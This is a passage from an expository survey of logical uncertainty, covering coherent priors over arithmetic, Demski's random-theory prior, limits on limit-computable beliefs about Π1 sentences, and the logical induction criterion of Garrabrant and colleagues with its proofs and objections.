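Each χi has probability at least 1/(i(i + 1)), so the Cournot condition holds. In each chosen model, a universal statement is true exactly when all its named instances are, so the Gaifman condition holds in each model and therefore in the mixture.

Gaifman and Snir built their undefinable prior in the same way, but all their worlds share the ordinary numbers. In this mixture, by contrast, the symbols of arithmetic can mean anything, so a person who wants to reason about numbers has to condition on axioms. She can condition on Q because the ordinary numbers form a separating model of Q, which makes P(Q) positive. The remaining models all agree with the ordinary numbers about every arithmetical sentence, so she becomes certain of every arithmetical truth.

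No algorithm can produce guesses that converge to this prior. If one could, dividing its guesses for "φ and Q" by its guesses for Q would give guesses that converge to the truth value of every arithmetical sentence φ, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The construction also doesn't include a method for finding the separating models in step 2. Hutter and colleagues describe another construction that goes through the sentences one at a time and divides the weight of each branch between a sentence and its negation. It requires determining which combinations of sentences have separating models, which no algorithm can do. They call the reasoning agent they build on this prior fictitious and leave approximating it as an open problem.

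### Extending a few beliefs to all sentences

In practice a person has opinions about only a few sentences. Hutter and colleagues show exactly when a coherent P can agree with those opinions. With n sentences, there are 2^n ways of making each one true or false. The opinions extend to a coherent P if and only if one can give each combination a weight so that:

- no weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1;
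- for each of the n sentences, the weights of the combinations in which it is true add up to the person's probability for it;
- every combination without a model has weight 0.

For a P that also satisfies the Gaifman condition, every combination without a separating model must have weight 0.

Ann, for instance, gave "every toss lands heads" probability 0.2 and "toss 0 lands heads" probability 0.6. The weights are then:

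| Every toss lands heads | Toss 0 lands heads | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.2 |
| true | false | 0, because this is impossible |
| false | true | 0.4 |
| false | false | 0.4 |

To get probabilities for all other sentences, we take a prior ξ that satisfies both conditions, condition it on each possible combination, and average the results with these weights. Ann's probability for a new sentence φ is 0.2 times ξ's probability for φ given the first row, plus 0.4 times its probability given each of the last two rows.

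Often more than one set of weights works. Hutter and colleagues then choose the set closest to ξ in relative entropy, which is the sum, over all combinations, of w log(w/v), where w is the combination's new weight and v is the weight ξ gives it. If the person is certain of all n sentences, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

The three test sentences show how little room this leaves for doubt about arithmetic. Suppose a person is certain of Q.

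| Her opinion | Extends to a coherent P? | Extends to one that satisfies the Gaifman condition? |
|---|---|---|
| "2^67 − 1 is prime": 0.043 | no, because Q refutes it | no |
| Con(PA): 0.9 | yes | no, because "Q, and not-Con(PA)" has no separating model |
| Twin prime conjecture: 0.95 | only if Q doesn't decide it | no |

Gaifman's local conditions allow the first opinion, but Hutter and colleagues' method can't start from it.

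We don't need to check all 2^n combinations if the sentences form a hierarchy, meaning that for any two of them, either they exclude each other or one implies the other. Impossible sentences must have probability 0. If several mutually exclusive sentences each imply φ, their probabilities must add up to at most the probability of φ, and to exactly that if φ implies that one of them is true. These conditions are enough for an extension to exist. Checking them still requires knowing which sentences imply which, so they don't remove the need for logical omniscience.

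### Drawing a theory at random

Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* started from a prior for predicting sequences of zeros and ones. A universal computer runs on random bits and its output is the sequence, so the prior favours sequences that short programs can produce. One could number all sentences and let the nth bit record whether the nth sentence is true. But this prior ignores what the bits stand for, so someone using it who had accepted φ would still give some probability to not-φ.

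Demski's solution is to build the theory itself at random:

1. Draw a sentence by choosing its symbols at random according to a simple grammar. Every sentence has a positive chance, and short sentences tend to have a higher one.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Return to step 1, and continue for ever.

P(φ) is the probability that φ is kept at some point. Demski starts with no axioms, but the process works in the same way if it starts with those of PA. The first draws might then go like this:

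| Draw | Sentence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "2^67 − 1 is prime" | discard | PA refutes it |
| 2 | not-Con(PA) | keep | PA doesn't prove Con(PA) |
| 3 | Con(PA) | discard | it contradicts draw 2 |
| 4 | "2^67 − 1 is composite" | keep | PA proves it |
| 5 | twin prime conjecture | unknown | nobody knows whether PA with not-Con(PA) refutes it |

If the process had drawn Con(PA) first, it would have kept that sentence and later discarded its negation. Both outcomes have positive probability, so P(Con(PA)) lies strictly between 0 and 1, and its exact value depends on the grammar.

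The prior is coherent over PA. A theorem of PA never contradicts the kept sentences, so the process keeps it as soon as it comes up, which happens with probability 1. For any φ, at least one of φ and not-φ is consistent with the kept sentences at every stage, so with probability 1 the process eventually keeps one of them and from then on discards the other. Each run therefore produces a completion of PA, and any probability measure over completions gives a coherent P.

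Any sentence that PA doesn't refute can come up on the first draw, so it has positive probability. The prior therefore satisfies the strong Cournot condition for models of PA. It can't also satisfy the Gaifman condition, because that would require certainty about Con(PA).

No algorithm can carry out step 2 exactly, because consistency is undecidable. Demski approximates P(φ) in rounds. In round t, the machine draws sentences until it has kept φ or not-φ. After each draw, it spends time t searching for a contradiction among the sentences it has kept, and if it finds one, it discards the last sentence. At the end of the round, it records whether it kept φ or not-φ. Any particular contradiction takes a finite time to find, so undetected ones become rarer as t grows, and the share of rounds that end with φ converges to P(φ). A machine can also calculate the probabilities of the draws instead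 of simulating them, so P is limit-computable, which means it cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition.

Demski thought the approximations might help with logical omniscience. If the proof of a theorem is too long to find in time t, the machine treats the theorem like any unproved sentence and estimates its probability from how well it fits the evidence. He expected the estimate for a universal statement to rise as more of its instances turn out to be true, but he couldn't make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation. He acknowledged that the probability of a universal statement need not approach 1 as its true instances accumulate. He thought this fits the semantics of first-order logic, which allows counterexamples that no term names, but is undesirable in other cases.

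### A true sentence that the limit disbelieves

Section 2 shows that no limit-computable P can be coherent over PA and satisfy the Gaifman condition, since such a P would assign probability 1 to every arithmetical truth. But that argument uses the condition for sentences with any number of quantifiers. A weaker requirement is that P(φ) = 1 for every true Π1 sentence φ, such as Con(PA).

Sawin and Demski studied this weaker demand at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in July 2013. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they proved that if probabilities converge to 1 on true Π1 sentences and satisfy some plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π2 sentences must have arbitrarily low limiting probabilities.

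A self-referential sentence is enough to prove this. Let M_1(φ), M_2(φ), M_3(φ), ... be a machine's guesses, with limit P(φ). We can assume that the machine repeats its last guess while it is still computing the next one, so that a bounded calculation determines each guess. Choose a small fraction ε. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which PA proves:

D if and only if for every m there is an n greater than m such that M_n(D) < ε.

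The right-hand side has the form "for every ... there is ...", so D is equivalent to a Π2 sentence.

Suppose D is false. Then there is a stage m after which the guesses for D never fall below ε, so P(D) is at least ε. For this m, "M_n(D) ≥ ε for all n greater than m" is a true Π1 sentence, so P gives it probability 1. PA proves that this sentence is incompatible with D, so P(D) = 0. This contradicts P(D) ≥ ε, so D must be true.

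Since D is true, the guesses at its probability fall below ε infinitely often. These guesses converge to P(D), so D is a true Π2 sentence with probability at most ε. Making ε much smaller adds little to the length of D, because a short formula can define a very small fraction.

A small change to D reduces its probability to exactly 0. Let D state instead that for every k ≥ 1 there is an n > k such that M_n(D) < 1/k. If D were false, then for some k the guesses M_n(D) would be at least 1/k for every n > k. P would be certain of the Π1 sentence that states this, which again forces P(D) = 0 and contradicts the guesses staying at or above 1/k. So D is true, its guesses come arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and their limit is 0.

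### Full coherence rules out even this

The proof needs only one coherence property, that a sentence incompatible with a sentence of probability 1 must have probability 0. One limit-computable assignment with this property gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence and 0 to every other sentence. A machine can approximate it by assigning 1 to each Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample. But this assignment gives 0 to many theorems of PA, so it is far from coherent.

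Full coherence over PA also requires that whatever follows from a sentence of probability 1 has probability 1. This makes the theorem's assumptions impossible to satisfy together: no limit-computable P that is coherent over PA gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. The proof first turns the guesses into verdicts that settle:

1. At stage n, find the earliest stage N for which all the guesses from N to n lie within 0.1 of M_N(φ). The verdict on φ is "yes" if M_N(φ) is greater than 1/2, and "no" otherwise. The guesses converge, so N changes only finitely often and the verdict settles. If it settles on "yes", P(φ) is greater than 0.4. If it settles on "no", P(φ) is at most 0.6.
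2. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence E that PA proves equivalent to "from some stage on, the verdict on E is always 'no'".
3. Suppose the verdict on E settles on "no" after stage m. The statement that it is "no" at every stage after m is then a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. E follows from it, so P(E) = 1. But P(E) is at most 0.6.
4. Suppose the verdict settles on "yes" after stage m. The statement that it is "yes" at every stage after m then has probability 1 and contradicts E, so P(E) = 0. But P(E) is greater than 0.4.

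So a coherent reasoner with limit-computable probabilities can't become certain of all true Π1 sentences, even by accepting low probabilities for some true Π2 sentences. She can give up limit-computability, as Hutter and colleagues do, and keep that certainty or even the whole Gaifman condition. Otherwise she must be less than certain of some true Π1 sentences, as with Demski's prior and the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues.

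Giving up certainty about some true Π1 sentences seems the smaller loss, because many people would be content with a high probability for Con(PA). It also needn't affect any particular sentence chosen in advance. If Demski's process starts with PA and Con(PA) as axioms, Con(PA) has probability 1. But by the second incompleteness theorem, PA + Con(PA) doesn't prove its own consistency, so the process gives Con(PA + Con(PA)) a probability below 1. If that sentence is also added as an axiom, the consistency of the new theory has a probability below 1 for the same reason.

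### Learning from proofs and from frequencies

Several later works modify Demski's process. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a version that draws random computer programs instead of random sentences. Its author developed this version with Demski and Benja Fallenstein. The work also gives a concrete computable approximation.

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* deals with a reasoner who has computable probabilities and conditions on each theorem as someone proves it. Learning "A implies B" tends to lower the probability of A and raise that of B, because it rules out the case where A is true and B is false. The article compares this with the way the Banach–Tarski paradox may make people doubt the axiom of choice. (The paradox is a theorem, proved with that axiom, that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size.)

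Suppose, for example, that the sentences A, B1, B2, B3, ... are independent and each has probability 1/2. A proof of "A implies B1" reduces the probability of A to 1/3. Further proofs that A implies B2 and B3 reduce it to 1/5 and then 1/9. Proofs that other sentences imply A would raise it again. Someone who chooses which implications to prove can therefore push the reasoner's probability for A up and down without telling her anything false.

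The order of the proofs therefore matters a great deal, and the existence of a coherent limit doesn't fix this weakness of conditioning on theorems. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents a solution by Sam Eisenstat. His prior uses Demski's process but requires only propositional consistency, which a machine can check with truth tables. Combined with his way of updating on proofs, the prior resists this kind of manipulation, and the probabilities still converge to a coherent assignment.

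Jeremy Hahn reports that the priors of Demski and of Hutter and colleagues also fail a requirement about statistical evidence. He proposes that if a person learns that 90% of the sentences φ(0), φ(1), ..., φ(N) are true, her probability for any particular one should be about 0.9, unless coherence requires another value. *Results from MIRI's December Workshop* gives an example in which exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have some property. Let n be the remainder when the whole-number part of 7^7^7^7 × π is divided by 10^100. With no other information about n, a sensible probability that n has the property is 0.9, but Demski's prior gives about 0.5. The sentence "n has the property" and its negation are almost equally long, so the process draws them about equally often. Both are consistent with the 90% figure, and the process usually keeps whichever it draws first.

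## Logical inductors: the trading criterion and coherence in the limit (2016)

Demski's process often settles an open question according to which sentence it draws first. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues instead treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices at which she must buy and sell bets. They require that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited gains from her while risking only a limited amount. They describe an algorithm that computes such prices and prove that the price of every sentence converges and that the limits are coherent over PA.

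### Theorems, shares and prices

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. D_n represents what someone has proved by day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

Each sentence has a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the price list P_n gives every sentence a price from 0 to 1, at which traders can buy or sell its shares. A price of 0.75 represents a probability of 0.75. Writing the prices down separates what a reasoner already believes from what she could work out with more effort. Most people know that "1 + 1 is even" is true, but they would have to count the ones to judge whether a long sum of ones is even.

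Nobody can wait until the truth of every sentence is known, so the theory values shares in each world that is still plausible. A world is any assignment of true or false to all sentences. It is plausible on day n if it makes every sentence in D_n true and follows the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not". Quantified sentences count as unanalysed units, so a world can make "for all x, φ(x)" true and φ(3) false until D_n contains the logical axiom that connects them. This is a very weak kind of consistency, but a machine can check it with truth tables for any finite set of sentences.

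On day 1 there are plausible worlds in which 2^67 − 1 is prime. They stop being plausible no later than the first day n on which D_n contains the negation of that sentence. Some worlds in which Con(PA) is true and some in which it is false stay plausible forever, because PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA). The worlds that are plausible on every day correspond exactly to the completions of PA.

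### What a trader may do

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day, which is a formula that specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. A trader that sells a share it doesn't own has to pay the dollar if the sentence is true. A trader is efficiently computable if it can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The choice of polynomial time isn't essential, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter statement of the theory, also notes. A stricter limit would give a less capable reasoner that needs less computing time.

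For example, a trader can compare the prices of φ and not-not-φ, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, trading a number of shares of each equal to the price difference. If φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 55 cents, the trader buys 0.15 shares of φ for 6 cents and sells 0.15 shares of not-not-φ for 8.25 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps 2.25 cents. This strategy requires no information about whether φ is true or what it means.

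The formulas can use prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, maxima, and division by a quantity that is always at least 1. All of these are continuous, so a tiny change in the prices can't produce a sudden jump in an order, and traders in effect see the prices with only finite precision. Without this restriction, a trader could exploit some sentences at any price. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence χ that PA proves equivalent to "the price of χ on day n is below 0.50". If the price is below 0.50, χ is true and traders should buy. Otherwise χ is false and traders should sell. A trader that could switch from buying to selling exactly at 0.50 would therefore profit at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at lower prices and sells at higher ones must do neither at some price in between.

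### Exploitation

A trader's net worth in a given world is its cash plus the value of its shares there. The cash can be negative, since the trader starts with nothing and pays for what it buys. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here are four traders after n days:

| What the trader does | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth | Exploits the prices? |
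|---|---|---|---|
| Buys one share of Con(PA) on day 1, at 0.90 | −0.90 | 0.10 | no |
| Buys one share of Con(PA) every day, at 0.90 | −0.90 × n | 0.10 × n | no, because its possible losses have no limit |
| Buys one share each of Con(PA) and not-Con(PA) every day, at 0.40 and 0.50 | 0.10 × n | 0.10 × n | yes |
| Buys one share of Con(PA) every day while its price falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/8 and so on | above −1 | above n − 1 | yes |

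The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is a computable sequence P_1, P_2, P_3, ... that meets this criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues present the criterion as a weaker version of the Dutch book arguments of Ramsey and de Finetti. In those arguments, a single set of bets with a guaranteed loss is enough to show that someone is incoherent. The criterion counts only betting strategies that an efficient program can find, and it ignores any limited loss. A reasoner who loses two cents on a ticket for "2^67 − 1 is prime" can still satisfy the criterion if she eventually stops making such mistakes.

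In another respect the criterion is stricter than de Finetti's, because the trader doesn't need a guaranteed profit. The last trader in the table might lose nearly a dollar and never gain anything, but it still exploits the prices because it risks a limited loss for an unlimited possible gain. Not requiring a guaranteed profit rules out dogmatic prices, and it is also the target of the most specific criticism of the criterion.

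### Computing the prices

With a single trader, the algorithm looks for prices at which the trader's strategy for the day can't gain. Any list of prices can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares the trader orders to buy, or lowering it by the number the trader orders to sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. The algorithm needs a list that this adjustment leaves unchanged.

With one sentence, such a price is easy to find. If the trader buys 0.6 − p shares when the price is p, then it buys 0.4 shares at a price of 0.2, and the adjusted price is 0.6. At 0.6 it buys nothing, so the price doesn't change. If the trader buys one share whatever the price, the only price that doesn't change is 1, and a share bought for a dollar can't make a profit.

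With k sentences, a price list is a point in a k-dimensional cube, and the adjustment maps the cube continuously to itself. Every such map leaves some point unchanged, by Brouwer's fixed point theorem. At that point, the trader buys only shares that cost 1 and sells only shares that cost 0, so it gains nothing in any world. The proof requires the strategies to be continuous.

The fixed point may include irrational prices, so the algorithm uses fractions close to them. The trader's largest possible gain varies continuously with the prices, so fractions that are close enough keep the gain on day n to at most 2^−n dollars. The total gain over all days therefore never exceeds 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar.

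The algorithm also has to handle all efficient traders at once, and some of them would run up unlimited losses. It therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. Before each trade, it works out how much of the budget would be left in each plausible world, and scales the trade down if it could lose more than that in any of them. For example, if a trader with a budget of one dollar has lost 60 cents in some plausible world, and its next order could lose another 80 cents there, the algorithm halves the order. It doesn't change the trades of a trader whose possible losses always stay below its budget.

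The algorithm lists the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. A program that fails to produce a valid strategy in time makes no trade that day. Nobody can tell in advance which traders are good or how large a budget they need, so the algorithm includes trader k with every budget b = 1, 2, 3, ... and multiplies its orders by 2^(−k−b). The sum of these orders defines one combined trader.

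The combined trader can lose at most 2 dollars, the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If trader k exploits the prices, some budget b is large enough not to restrict it. Its weighted gains then have no upper limit, and the other traders can reduce them by at most 2 dollars. So if any efficient trader exploits the prices, the combined trader does too.

On each day n, the algorithm sets prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^−n. The combined trader's net worth therefore stays below a dollar in every world. It doesn't exploit the prices, so no efficient trader does.

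All of this is computable because each day's work is finite:

- Trader k starts on day k, so only n traders are active on day n.
- Above a certain budget, which the machine can calculate, the cap makes no difference on day n. The infinitely many larger budgets therefore reduce to one term.
- The active traders deal in finitely many sentences. A machine can go through all the ways of making these true or false and check which of them fit D_n.
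- The machine tries lists of fractions one after another and tests each against all these assignments. The fixed point theorem guarantees that the search ends.

### Prices converge

Suppose the price of some sentence φ never settled, so that it fell below 0.40 and rose above 0.60 infinitely often. A trader could buy a share whenever the price was below 0.40 and sell it when the price rose above 0.60. It would make at least 20 cents each time, whether or not φ is true.

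This sketch needs two corrections. The trader's orders must vary continuously with prices, so it has to phase them in. It must also limit its holdings. A trader that bought and sold 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would profit from each round, but its possible losses in the middle of a round would grow without limit.

The trader always holds between 0 and 1 shares. At prices below 0.40, it buys enough to hold a full share. As the price rises from 0.40 to 0.45, it buys a smaller and smaller fraction of that amount, and at 0.45 it stops buying. It starts to sell at 0.55 and sells everything it holds at prices above 0.60.

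Let B be the total quantity it has bought so far and S the total it has sold. It paid at most 0.45 per share and received at least 0.55, so its cash is at least

0.55 × S − 0.45 × B = 0.05 × (B + S) − 0.5 × (B − S).

The trader's current holding, B − S, is at most 1, so its cash is at least 0.05 × (B + S) − 0.5. Its shares can't have negative value, so its net worth is never below −0.50 in any world. Because the price keeps returning to both extremes, the trader fills and empties its holding infinitely often, so B + S and its net worth grow without limit. The trader is efficiently computable because its formula for day n only repeats the same short rule for each day up to n.

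No such trader can exist against a logical inductor, so its prices can't oscillate in this way. Nobody has to know in advance that φ's price will oscillate, or between which levels, because the efficient traders include one with the right levels built in. The same argument works for any two levels, and a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that doesn't oscillate between any two levels converges. The limit P_∞(φ) therefore exists for every sentence φ, including the twin prime conjecture.

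### The limit is coherent

If φ had a limiting price of 0.40 and its negation one of 0.50, the sum of their prices would eventually stay below 0.95, and a trader could then buy one share of each every day. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in any plausible world, so the pair is always worth a dollar. The trader would gain at least 5 cents a day and so exploit the prices. If the limits added up to 1.10, a trader could exploit the prices by selling both shares instead, so the limits must add up to exactly 1.

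Garrabrant and colleagues use traders of this kind for each of the conditions of coherence over PA.

First, if PA proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1. If the limit were 0.90, then from some day on the price would stay below 0.95 and φ would follow from D_n by truth tables. A trader that bought one share every day from then on would gain more than 5 cents per share in every plausible world.

Second, if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ). Suppose the limits for φ and ψ were 0.30 and 0.20, but the limit for "φ or ψ" was 0.60. The trader would wait until D_n ruled out both being true and the prices were close to their limits. Every day after that, it would sell "φ or ψ" and buy φ and ψ, receiving about 0.60 and paying about 0.50. The payouts on these shares would cancel in every plausible world. If "φ or ψ" were too cheap, the trader would do the reverse.

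By Gaifman's theorem about coherent assignments, P_∞ comes from a probability measure over the completions of PA. The price of "2^67 − 1 is prime" converges to 0, and the prices of Con(PA) and its negation converge to values that sum to 1. P_∞ is limit-computable because a machine can compute each day's prices, which converge to it. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that Demski's prior was already coherent and limit-computable. They see the main advantage of logical inductors as how the prices behave before proofs are found.

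### When no proof has arrived

A real bookmaker would pay out on a mathematical sentence only when someone proved it. The argument about φ and its negation would then fail for Con(PA), because PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation. A trader that bought both for 0.90 would never get its dollar. Anyone could sell both at any positive price and never have to pay, which would push both prices to 0. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that such a market would only estimate whether a sentence is provable.

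Valuing shares by plausible worlds avoids this. The pair is worth a dollar in every plausible world from the first day, even though nobody ever learns which share is worth the dollar. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, PA proves "φ or ψ" but decides neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total. Once "φ or ψ" is in D_n, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

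Delay causes a different problem for a trader that buys shares in theorems before their proofs arrive. Until the proof is in D_n, there are plausible worlds in which the theorem is false and the share is worthless. This does little harm with a single theorem, because the trader can wait for the proof before buying, as in the argument for P_∞(φ) = 1, but a trader that waited for each proof in an endless series of theorems would miss the low prices.

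Suppose a share of φ_n costs 90 cents on day n and the proof of φ_n arrives only on day 2^n. A trader that buys one share of φ_n each day is certain to make 10 cents on each in the end. But by day 1,000 only the first nine proofs have arrived. The trader has gained 90 cents on those nine shares and could still lose about 892 dollars on the other 991. Its possible losses grow without limit, so it doesn't exploit the prices.

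The solution in *Logical Induction* is to limit how much the trader has at stake on unsettled sentences. It could hold only one unsettled share at a time:

| Day of purchase | Share | Day of the proof | Total gain after the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ_1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | φ_2 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 4 | φ_4 | 16 | 0.30 |
| 16 | φ_16 | 65,536 | 0.40 |

This trader exploits the prices because it never risks more than 90 cents and its gains have no upper limit. The gains grow extremely slowly, but the criterion doesn't limit how long they can take.

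### Debts to Gaifman, and to Gaifman and Snir

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only two, computability and resistance to exploitation by efficient traders, and they prove that versions of ten others follow from the criterion.

One of the ten is coherence in the limit, which "Logical Induction" credits to Gaifman's 1964 paper. It allows a reasoner's beliefs to be inconsistent at any given time, but requires the beliefs she would reach with infinite time to be coherent. Gaifman's paper also supplied the last step in the proof.

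"Logical Induction" describes its approach as a merger of Gaifman's framework with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, both from 1964. Solomonoff combined the forecasts of all computable predictors and gave more weight to the simpler ones and to those with better records. A logical inductor combines traders in a similar way, but the traders don't have to forecast anything, only find mistakes in prices that already reflect everyone's trades. The algorithm's only input is the day's theorems. If the basic sentences are numbered, these are statements such as "number 92,305 or number 19,666 is true".

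Another of the ten properties is non-dogmatism, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Carnap. They name Gaifman and Snir among those who demanded it. In their own version, P_∞ must give a positive probability to every sentence that PA doesn't refute, including not-Con(PA). Gaifman and Snir's definition doesn't require a positive probability for not-Con(PA).

The list also includes the Gaifman condition, stated as a requirement of eventual certainty about true Π1 sentences. Logical inductors fail this condition, as every coherent, limit-computable P must. They therefore achieve one of the two aims that *Logical Induction* takes from the 1964 paper by giving up the other.

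### The limit itself fails the criterion

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a trader can exploit any price list that stays the same every day, including P_∞. P_∞ therefore fails the test, even though a logical inductor's prices converge to it.

The argument uses a sequence of sentences E_1, E_2, E_3, ... such that PA rules out no combination of answers to them. There are 2^m ways to answer the first m, and exactly one is right, so in a coherent price list their prices add up to 1. Starting with no answers, one can always add whichever next answer gives the cheaper combination. Each step at least halves the price, so the combination reached after m steps costs at most 2^−m.

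The trader works through all combinations of every length. Each day it sells yesterday's purchase, gets its dollar back because the price hasn't changed, and spends it on the next combination. It never risks more than a dollar. In a world where all the cheaper answers are true, its holdings are worth at least 2^m − 1 dollars on the day it owns the m-step combination. Its possible gain therefore has no upper limit. (The post took its sentences from a series of consistency statements. A comment under it points out that these aren't independent, since Con(PA + Con(PA)) implies Con(PA), and suggests self-referential sentences instead.)

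The prices of an actual logical inductor can respond to this trader by rising when it wants to buy. A fixed list can't respond. The post concludes that the criterion seems too strong, because it restricts how the prices approach their limit and not only what the limit is. It suggests two ways of weakening the definition of exploitation:

1. The trader's gain must be unlimited in a set of worlds with positive probability.
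2. The trader's net worth must actually tend to infinity in some world, and not just reach ever higher peaks between losses.

The first change isn't enough by itself. If a price list treats the answers like fair coin tosses, every m-step combination costs 2^−m dollars. In every world, the trader's holdings are then worth 2^m − 1 dollars on some day, so the set of worlds with unlimited gains has probability 1. The second change isn't enough either, according to the same comment, which sketches a trader that buys ever longer conjunctions. The trader spends 2^−n dollars on the nth conjunction, which is chosen to cost at most 2^−n dollars a share, so it spends at most a dollar in all. If all the conjunctions are true, it ends up with infinitely many winning shares, which it never sells.

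Combining the two changes does work for a constant, coherent list. Every trade exchanges shares for their expected value according to the list, so the trader's expected net worth is always 0. Suppose the trader could never lose more than a dollar, but its net worth tended to infinity in a set of worlds with probability 0.1. Then on some day its net worth would be above 20 dollars in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.05. Its expected net worth that day would be at least 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 1 = 0.05 dollars, which contradicts its being 0. The same argument works for any positive probability and any finite limit on losses.

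The original result does not affect the theorems about logical inductors. The definition covers only computable sequences of prices, and P_∞ is not computable, so nobody proposed it as a logical inductor. But the result is awkward for anyone who regards the criterion as a general standard of rationality, because a reasoner who had reached the coherent limit would violate it. Garrabrant and colleagues claim only that the criterion captures "a portion of what it means to do good reasoning about logical facts".

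### Other objections and later work

The criterion puts no constraint on the prices of any particular day. One could replace a logical inductor's first million price lists with lists that give some contradiction a price of 0.50, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can gain only a limited amount in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind and acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run or in the limit. Gaifman and Snir's convergence theorem has the same weakness. Both theorems show that certain demands can be met together, but this doesn't help someone decide whether to trust today's number.

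Another objection is that a logical inductor's prices respond to arguments only indirectly. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) studies procedures that estimate a mathematical quantity from heuristic arguments about it, for example by presuming that two expressions are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary. The paper calls this deductive reasoning and contrasts it with the inductive reasoning of a logical inductor, which gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. A good argument about the twin prime conjecture would affect the conjecture's price only through traders that use such arguments and have built up wealth by trading on other sentences. One can reply that the traders already include every efficient way of turning heuristic arguments into bets. But a trader's initial influence depends on its place in the list of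 traders, not on the quality of the argument it uses.

The proposal is still well regarded in the field. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it to mathematicians as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or disproved.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* nevertheless concludes in 2026 that there is still no fully satisfying framework for studying computable priors over a language that contains arithmetic. It proposes replacing truth in the standard model with provability, which allows priors that an arithmetical formula of fairly low complexity can define, but none that a machine can compute. Logical inductors are no exception, because the prices a machine can compute each day needn't be coherent, while P_∞ is coherent but only limit-computable.

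## What a logical inductor's limit says about unprovable sentences

Coherence over PA alone would let the probability of Con(PA) converge to any value from 0 to 1, but the trading criterion rules out both endpoints. The limit P_∞ of a logical inductor over PA therefore assigns Con(PA) a probability below 1, which violates the Gaifman condition. Giving up that condition removes one of the two obstacles that Gaifman and Snir found for definable priors in 1982, but the other remains.

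### Sentences and theories that PA leaves open

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that P_∞(φ) is above 0 if PA doesn't refute φ, and below 1 if PA doesn't prove φ. They call this property non-dogmatism. The proof uses the trader that bought Con(PA) at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the price of a sentence that PA doesn't refute tended to 0, such a trader could exploit the market, because on every day some plausible world makes the sentence true.

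The theorem is only about limits. Under Cromwell's rule, which the statistician Dennis Lindley named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to "think it possible that you may be mistaken", probabilities of 0 and 1 are reserved for statements that are logically false or true. A natural version for mathematics would forbid a price of 0 for any sentence that nobody has refuted yet. Logical inductors can break this version on any particular day, but if PA never refutes the sentence, its price can't stay at 0 or converge to 0.

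A theory with infinitely many axioms needs a stronger guarantee. Suppose we start with PA, add Con(PA), then add the statement that the enlarged theory is consistent, and continue in this way. If each new statement had probability 1/2 given the earlier ones, the first n together would have probability 2^−n, and all of them together would have probability 0, even though each statement on its own would have positive probability.

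Garrabrant and colleagues exclude this with a theorem they call uniform non-dogmatism. Suppose a machine can list the sentences φ1, φ2, φ3, ... and all of them together are consistent with PA. Then there is a fixed ε > 0 such that P_∞ gives "φ1 and ... and φn" a probability of at least ε for every n. They credit Demski with the first formal statement of this requirement. The proof uses a whole family of traders:

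1. Trader k starts on day k. It buys shares of these conjunctions, but only at prices below 1/(k + 1), and it stops when it holds k + 1 shares. It therefore never spends more than a dollar.
2. Suppose no ε works. Then for every k, the price of some conjunction eventually falls so low that trader k buys all its k + 1 shares.
3. The listed sentences are consistent with PA, so some plausible world makes them all true. In that world trader k's shares are worth k + 1 dollars, and its net worth is at least k.
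4. No single trader in the family exploits the prices, because trader k can never gain more than k + 1 dollars. But one can combine them, for example by running trader 4^j at 2^−j of its normal size for j = 1, 2, 3, ... The combination can lose at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar. For every j there is a plausible world in which it is worth at least 2^−j × 4^j − 1 = 2^j − 1 dollars.

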